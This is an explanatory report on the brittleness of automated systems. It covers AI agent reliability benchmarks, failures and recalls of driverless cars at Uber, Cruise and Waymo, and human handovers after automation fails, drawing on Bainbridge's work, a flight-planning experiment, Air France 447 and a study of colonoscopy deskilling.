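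The sensitivity to wording is more surprising, since the main advantage of these agents over menus was that they accepted any wording. Most of the newest models handled rewording on the airline tasks, but several handled it much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little harm. On an open-ended question, a slight misreading may send the agent to different websites and affect every later step.

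GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and some may also have changed the task. In one published example, a customer's three checked bags became "a few bags with me". That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but such small changes would make agents look more sensitive to wording than they are.

A company might use an agent's confidence to decide when to bring in a person, letting the agent handle the calls it is most confident about and sending the rest to clerks. This works only if the agent is more confident on the calls that succeed than on those that fail. If an agent reports 70 percent confidence on every call and succeeds on 70 percent of them, its confidence is accurate on average, but the company can't use it to choose which calls to transfer. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.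 Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They used two sets of tasks, each with one arrangement of surrounding software, and the AI judge they used to detect violations may make mistakes. They turned off random variation in the models' wording where they could, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use. Their choice and weighting of measures are also partly matters of judgement. They recommend that agents reach minimum scores before deployment, especially agents that act without human review.

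### Whether capability brings reliability with it

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in which tasks they fail and how predictably they fail, so reliability needs separate attention. One objection to the study is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it.

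The objection is stronger than that reply allows. If average accuracy is *a*, the consistency score can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success on every attempt would serve eight customers in a row correctly 92 percent of the time. So agents do become consistent as they become more capable, well before they are perfect, provided that people don't respond to better agents by giving them harder work. But high accuracy on the original instructions doesn't guarantee a similar minimum when they are reworded. An agent could get 99 percent of the originals right and still fail on many of the reworded versions.

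METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a related gap in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, but tasks had to be as short as about three hours for it to succeed 80 percent of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true gap could be wider.

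A user who needs four successes in five should therefore expect to give such a model much shorter tasks than its headline figure suggests. But the fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent figures is evidence against brittleness, at least as tasks get longer. If performance collapsed at a certain length, the two figures would be almost the same. The gap means that success declines gradually, though it doesn't show how the model would handle a short task of an unfamiliar kind.

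### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages what it keeps in memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports the model's results on the foundation's test of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories.

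That huge difference isn't necessarily a sign of brittleness. The puzzles were equally unfamiliar in both cases, and a model may do worse with a poorer record of its earlier moves, as a person would without a notepad. To test for brittleness, the foundation would have to keep the same harness and vary the puzzles.

The performance of customer-service lines also depends on the software around the language model. Six of the voice systems that Meyer and colleagues tested used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same instructions and tools. The best completed 36.4 percent of its calls and the worst 17.3 percent.

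## Driverless cars and rare road conditions

A driverless car also depends on how its software fits together, because each program in the chain uses the results of the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect an object. Classification software labels it as a pedestrian, a truck or a plastic bag, and a tracker follows its position. Prediction software estimates where it will go next. Planning software chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control software turns that plan into steering and braking.

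Newer cars use learned models for most of these steps and sometimes merge several into one, but the steps still help engineers find where a failure began. Errors early in the chain are hard to correct later. If the classifier labels a waiting cyclist as a parked vehicle, the prediction software will forecast no movement. The planner may then choose a path that the cyclist is about to cross, even though both programs worked properly with the information they received.

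### Where a car may drive and how it stops

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a company declares its driving system fit. Because this is only a declaration, a car can be inside the domain but outside its operating envelope. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, has filed a statement and map of its domain with California's utilities commission. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved that version of the domain on 21 November 2025.

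A map can keep a driverless car on roads the company has approved, but a work crew may have closed a lane on one of those roads an hour ago, or a storm may have just flooded it. Unless somebody updates the map in time, the car has to recognise the condition itself.

A driverless car needs a fallback state for when it can't continue. Usually it stops in its lane, as many Waymo cars did in San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, or pulls over. Neither response suits all conditions, because stopping is dangerous with a truck close behind and pulling over requires a clear path to the kerb.

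### Why rare situations dominate late development

Engineers can deal with lane changes and red lights early because ordinary driving supplies many examples of them. They are then left with an enormous number of situations that each occur very rarely. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

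Some invented numbers show why the last part takes so long. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation that a car meets once in 100 million miles each, and another 100,000 kinds that it meets once in a billion miles each. Each group then produces one unusual situation every 10,000 miles. Suppose also that the car fails the first time it meets each kind, and that engineers then repair the whole fleet perfectly. After *m* million miles, the expected number of failures per 10,000 miles is

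exp(−*m*/100) + exp(−*m*/1,000)

The failure rate starts at 2 per 10,000 miles and falls to 1.27 after 100 million miles. After 500 million it is still 0.61, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the rarer group of conditions. The rate falls by 0.73 over the first 100 million miles but by less than 0.08 over the fifth.

Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, as reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, each further 100 million miles takes about a year.

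Real repairs can make progress faster or slower than these assumptions imply. One repair may cover many related situations, but it may also be incomplete or break something that used to work.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver was not watching the road. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

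| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
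| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The car therefore had about four seconds to start braking and still stop before reaching her, ignoring the moment that brakes take to build up force.

The software wasted those seconds because each time it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything newly classified as an "other object" as stationary, and often assumed that anything newly classified as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The sensors had recorded Herzberg moving steadily across the road, but the predictions did not include this movement. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not planned for people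 crossing away from crosswalks.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to stop cars from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

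Each of these choices had a reason. A prediction made for a car may be misleading if the object turns out to be a bicycle, and a vehicle that brakes at shadows is also dangerous. Together, the choices were disastrous when the software kept changing its classification of an object, as it did with a person wheeling a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

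### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and its 2024 report to their boards includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman. The car therefore pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed still. One of its side cameras showed her lower legs the whole time. The car stopped again only because the software misclassified the abnormal motion of a rear wheel as a mechanical fault.

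Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped the door. The rule is safe only if nobody is under the car, which is the case in most collisions. A fallback like this therefore works only under certain conditions, just as normal automated driving does. It is also most likely to start when the car's model of its surroundings is wrong, since such errors often cause the problem that triggers it.

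Exponent's engineers judged that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would have checked before driving on, but they did not claim that such a driver would necessarily have avoided hitting the woman. Cruise told NHTSA that, without new software, a similar collision might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range that is about as precise as an estimate from one event can be.

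### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Cruise left the robotaxi business in 2024, and the longest current record comes from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. Driverless-car recalls rarely require the cars to return to a workshop. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after* explains that US law requires a company to report a safety defect even if it has already repaired every car. The 2025 recall covered crashes into chains and gates, and Waymo had finished the repair months earlier.

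| Problem | Vehicles | Reported to NHTSA | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | December 2025 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 30 April or 1 May 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 12 June 2026 | Software update, 16–29 June |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | No freeway service; no final repair by 30 November |
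| Moving off against a police hand signal | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | Software update, completed 6 November |

The vehicle counts overlap, because each recall covers most or all of the same fleet.

The flood recall began with an incident on 20 April involving an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its sensors worked, but it responded wrongly to what they detected. Waymo had no fix ready, so it narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather limits and altered maps to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

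Sources give different dates for this filing. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* gives 30 April, a letter from NHTSA gives 1 May, and the published report is dated 6 May. Dates for the construction-zone recall also differ. NHTSA's letter dates Waymo's report to 12 June, but the published versions are dated 17 June and 2 July. The published dates seem to belong to later versions, so the earlier ones are a better guide to when Waymo told the regulator.

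California allowed Waymo to drive on highways from early 2024, but the company told reporters at the time that it had "no immediate plans" to do so, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The construction-zone failures began the next spring in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs at closed ramps into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed its procedures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

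NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars that entered freeway construction zones in May may have failed to recognise the zones, put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second would be a planning error, in which the car avoids one hazard by driving into another. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it.

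Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be inside one. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June, according to its own filing, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the return to July.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The company's next filing lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

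California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". According to the Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The accounts of three cars on 5 November and three on 9 November seem to describe the same event, but the dates could both be right if the 5 November cars are among the eight in the filing. Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide.

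The hand-signal recall stems from a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the only detailed account, says a Waymo car stopped when an officer waved for it to do so. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car, which judged the junction to be empty, moved off and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. As in Tempe, the car seems to have lost information it needed from a few seconds earlier, in this case an order to stop that still applied.

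### What repeated repairs show

The filings only partly support the conclusion that Waymo keeps trying and failing to repair one fault. The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps and the Bay Area cars drove between cones, but the car at the police slowdown faced neither. These may be separate faults in the software. They look like one fault to us because a human driver would understand in all three situations that the road ahead is closed, without having to learn about signs, cones and patrol cars separately. A system that has to learn each one separately is likely to fail again when a closure is signalled in a fourth way.

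The counts are also not enough to show whether the June update worked. Waymo's filings list 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November, but not how many closures the cars handled correctly. If the cars met 1,000 closures in the spring, their failure rate was 1.3 percent, and it would have fallen to about 0.1 percent if they met 10,000 in the autumn but hardly changed if they met 1,000 again. Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, so its cars probably met more closures in the autumn, but nobody outside the company can say how many more.

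Five of the 24 entries also happened on one day in Phoenix, and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer situations.

The school-bus recall shows how a change in one part of a system can cause a failure in another. Waymo's cars had long moved out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles without trouble. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The old feature and the new prediction method could each have worked correctly on their own.

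Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports that the Austin school district recorded a twentieth violation after the announced repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

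Peña's claim could still be true. State school-transport directors estimate, from one-day counts by bus drivers, that Americans illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times a school year. A company's cars could do this less often than human drivers and still break the law regularly. Waymo hasn't published the comparison, and citations can't show whether the claim is true, because a car gets one only if somebody notices the violation.

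A long list of recalls may also reflect close monitoring. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted six by June 2026, so the November pair are the seventh and eighth. Waymo found the first known school-bus case in its own records, unprompted by a citation, and no agency collects a similar list of near misses for each human driver. The best evidence that a repair had generalised would be good performance on kinds of closure that the engineers hadn't used to develop the repair.

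### Crash rates compared with human drivers'

The same fleet has a strong record on injuries. The most detailed peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It compares the fleet's crash rates over its driverless miles up to January 2025 with rates for human drivers in the same cities, based on police-reported crashes.

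Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because such crashes are rare. The estimate is more precise for collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent lower, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

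Human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own to NHTSA, so comparing the raw crash rates would be unfair to Waymo. Researchers correct for this by raising the human rate, and the result then depends partly on the size of the correction. This matters less for serious crashes, which seldom go unreported. Researchers also adjust the human rate to match where Waymo drives, because busy streets produce more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

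In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead of police reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury. Human drivers in the same areas would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's advantage was nearly as large over people driving new cars with modern safety aids. With only two injury claims, chance could also explain part of the difference. A fleet that averaged seven claims over that many miles could occasionally have just two, so the true reduction in injury claims might be nearer 72 percent than the observed 92.

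Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote that study, so Waymo staff worked on both comparisons. NPR, which discloses that Google funds it, reports that analyses by *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. These outlets are independent of Waymo, but much of the public crash data comes from the company's own reports.

Waymo's more recent figures are similar. In December 2025 it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. Peña's "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes restates the 92 percent figure, since one twelfth is about 8 percent. By September 2026 Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in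 a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

These studies leave little doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver does, though the exact margin is uncertain. The average driver is a lenient standard, however, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Both studies ended before Waymo opened its freeway service, so they offer no direct evidence about the roads where most of the 2026 failures occurred. Deaths are so rare that the fleet has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate reliably with that of human drivers.

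### Injuries or the kind of error

A driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make strange mistakes. Waymo's software prevents many ordinary crashes caused by drinking or phone use, and unusual road closures are too small a share of its driving to cancel that gain.

Few human drivers would make some of these mistakes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, describes the first time he met a police slowdown on a Californian freeway, where a patrol car was weaving across the lanes with its lights on. He didn't know why, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. Human drivers also make some of the other mistakes. Crashes in American road-work zones kill more than 800 people a year, and nearly all of those crashes happen with a human at the wheel.

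One view is that only injuries should count, since a victim is no better off when the error is a familiar one, such as drunk driving. In the insurance study, Waymo had 24 fewer injury claims than expected over 25.3 million miles. Its 2026 filings list 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes, and the accounts of them mention no injuries. Those entries would have had to cause an average of one injury claim each to offset that reduction. Even at its 2025 pace, the fleet would cover 25 million miles about every three months, so it would avoid a similar number of claims each quarter if the rates held.

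That calculation compares city streets with freeways, where one fast-moving car could kill several road workers. Twenty-four entries without an injury are also limited evidence of safety. If the entries were independent, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 12 percent, and because they came in clusters, it could be higher. The kind of error a car makes can reveal a danger before enough people have been hurt for it to appear in the crash rate.

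Strange errors can also defeat precautions that work on human drivers. Road crews put out cones and flashing lights, and police weave across lanes, because they expect drivers to understand these signals. If a driverless car doesn't respond correctly, the crew behind the cones has little other protection. The workers who bear that risk may not benefit from the crashes prevented elsewhere. Baron reports that Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. People may well accept a death that looks like bad luck, but they are less likely to do so if it happens in a coned-off lane after several recalls.

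Expected harm is the better basis for a decision, provided it includes harm that hasn't happened yet. Strange errors are some of the best evidence about such harm. The decision can then differ by type of road. California's order, for example, keeps Waymo off freeways until the company demonstrates that its repairs work, but allows its cars to stay on the city streets where the evidence of fewer injuries was collected.

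## When the system hands control back to a person

Most automated systems rely on a person as the last resort. When an autopilot or a refinery's control computer reaches its limits, somebody has to take over, often with little warning. Engineers call this return of control a handover. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so the car has to find a safe way to stop on its own.

How much a person can do about a system's mistakes depends on their role in its decisions. If a bank's card fraud software only flags a suspicious transfer and a clerk has to approve the block, the clerk is "in the loop". If the software blocks the transfer itself while a clerk watches and can reverse the block, the clerk is "on the loop". When the software declines a card in a shop within a second, people are "out of the loop" because nobody at the bank can intervene in time.

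A stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone is supervising. A clerk can check ten blocks an hour properly, but if a fault produces 2,000 an hour, she has no time to decide when to press the button. A supervisor can also be "out of the loop" because she has lost track of what the system is doing. According to *Human Automation Teaming*, designers added human overseers because automation was brittle or incomplete, but those overseers have usually lost track of the system by the time it hands them a problem.

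### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why handovers tend to go badly. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep the rest, usually watching the automatic controls and taking over when something goes wrong.

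Operators need skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced. The process is also probably behaving strangely when the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than usual.

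The person taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the process was behaving. Someone who has to answer an alarm at once must act on much less information.

People can't sustain the constant attention that would help them take over. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

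Even an attentive operator can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, a task Bainbridge called impossible. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation might need the most investment in operator training.

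Suppose 20 operators run a plant where someone has to take over from the automation 200 times a year, so each does it about ten times. If better automation cuts that to two a year, each operator will wait about ten years between takeovers. Even if the chance of a mistake then rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4, the plant will have one mistake every two years instead of two a year. Automating could still be the right decision, but the owner would be wrong to assume that the operators will handle the remaining emergencies as well as they used to.

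### Thirty pilots and a flight-planning aid

A person who only has to approve a suggestion may have more time than one who has to take over the controls. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how well people reviewing suggestions catch a brittle program's mistakes. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute aircraft around bad weather on a desktop computer.

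The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a map and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The constraints version also let them ask for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both features and displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. All the pilots worked through the same four cases.

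The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The researchers chose it because the program's model did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. The automatic version therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might have grown and merged, although a western route was more sensible.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route in detail |
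|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on four pilots in the automatic group and one in the sketching group. If five of the 20 pilots in those groups would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time.

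The first case gives stronger evidence that suggestions influence people. With each of the constraints and automatic versions, nine of the ten pilots took the program's route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes did, and six stayed further away. Drawing a route made them look closely at where it approached the storm, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. All these routes were reasonable, so the suggestions did no harm here.

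In the second case, the other versions helped. Of the 20 pilots who used them, 19 went north. Four sketchers went south into headwinds, on a route that used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. The sketchers also had trouble in the third case, where one flew all the way around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

Several of the pilots who accepted the program's eastern route had first worked out the western route. They rejected it because they saw moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the program's suggestion without examining it as critically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, since it doesn't tell designers what to change.

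Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, returned to this work and added 27 airline dispatchers. They trace brittleness to designers failing to anticipate cases, deliberately oversimplifying models or misjudging how programs would behave, and to mistakes in carrying out a design. The usual "safety valve", as they call it, is to leave the final decision to a person. But an early suggestion from the system can change how that person assesses the whole situation, and a bad one can lead to a bad decision.

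This affects any estimate of how many errors a human check will catch. Suppose 1 in 100 of the plans a program suggests is bad, and people working alone would choose 1 in 10 of those bad plans themselves. A manager might expect 1 bad plan in 1,000 to get through. If seeing the suggestion raises the 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, as it may have done in the third case, 4 in 1,000 will get through.

### Air France Flight 447

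The 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 is an unusually well-documented example of a handover that required a person to take control at once. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls, because the captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier. Ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed sensors, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did. The flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the full protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose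 to recover.

The copilot who was flying took the controls immediately. He corrected a roll but also pulled the nose up, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he partly lowered the nose. After 31 seconds, the left-hand display showed the correct speed again. After 44 seconds, the aircraft was still flying, with the roll under control and the wing meeting the air at an angle of slightly less than 5 degrees.

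Two seconds later, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, the angle of attack passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

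The disconnection was justified, because the autopilot could not fly safely with contradictory speed readings. But the automation handed over everything at once and reduced the stall protection at the same moment. The horizontal stabiliser, which adjusts automatically to the pilot's commands, then moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

The displays made the situation harder to understand. As AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes, pilots of this aircraft had no direct reading of the angle between the wing and the air. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall was getting worse, because the measured speeds had become so low that the system treated them as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

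All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The stall exercises the BEA lists for the two copilots were part of earlier courses on another aircraft, the A320, in 1998 and 2004. Long flights also gave them little practice in take-offs and landings. The copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours in six months but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. His colleague had not landed an A330 for more than two months before the outward flight, which he flew partly to keep his qualification current. This fits Bainbridge's argument, although flying hours don't measure how much skill either man had lost.

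The crew also made serious mistakes. The copilot who was flying held the nose up through most of the stall. The other copilot noticed the climb but read out the system's messages in a disorganised way. He later took the controls without announcing it, and the first copilot took them back almost immediately, also without announcing it. The BEA, as quoted by AVweb, said the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of cooperation "fed on each other".

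Journalists read the same report on Air France 447 very differently. Popham (2012), in *Final verdict on Air France 447*, stresses the failure of the flight director, which displays guidance for the pilot, under a headline about sensors leaving the pilots "helpless". Flying's *The Final Chapter* links almost all the events to the crew's training and expectations. "Helpless" is too strong, because one correct airspeed reading had returned before the final stall began, and other crews of A330s and similar A340s had kept control after losing their airspeed readings while cruising. But the later behaviour of the stall warning would have confused even a better-trained crew.

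### Doctors after AI arrives

It is hard to tell from a crash whether the pilots had lost skill or were overwhelmed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided work in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The comparison was possible because the doctors still did some examinations without the software after it was introduced.

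When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, it led doctors working without it to find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

The study can't establish that the software was the cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients or workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to prompts. Better training might restore a lost skill but would do less to change a habit of waiting for prompts.

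The fall also doesn't mean patients were worse off overall, since the software may have helped doctors find more adenomas while it was on. A hospital that can always use it may gain on balance. The fall matters if the software breaks down, or if it misses a type of growth it detects poorly and the doctor is no longer looking as hard.

### When people do cope

People often succeed after automation fails. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle, and the computers twice pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control and landed at an airfield in Western Australia. Even in the third flight-planning case, six of the ten pilots who used the automatic version rejected its poor route.

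*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that the variability of human behaviour is an asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. The freedom to depart from a procedure let the Qantas pilots save their aircraft, but it also let the Air France pilots stall theirs. If designers remove that freedom to prevent errors like the Air France stall, they can't count on it for recoveries like the Qantas one.

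Accident reports are a poor guide to how often handovers succeed or fail. A pilot who calmly takes over from an autopilot that can't handle the situation may generate only a maintenance note, while a crash leads to an investigation that lasts years. To know how reliably handovers work, an airline would have to count all of them, including the uneventful ones.

### Making handovers easier

Air France 447 suggests that a system should warn people before it hands over control, and should hand over in stages if it can. Brandt, Russell and colleagues complain in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* that aircraft systems are often brittle and rarely degrade gracefully. Bainbridge, however, didn't want computers to degrade gracefully, because a gradual failure is hard to notice, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead. An autopilot could address both concerns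 by announcing at once that its speed readings disagree, while holding the nose and thrust steady long enough for the pilots to assess the problem.

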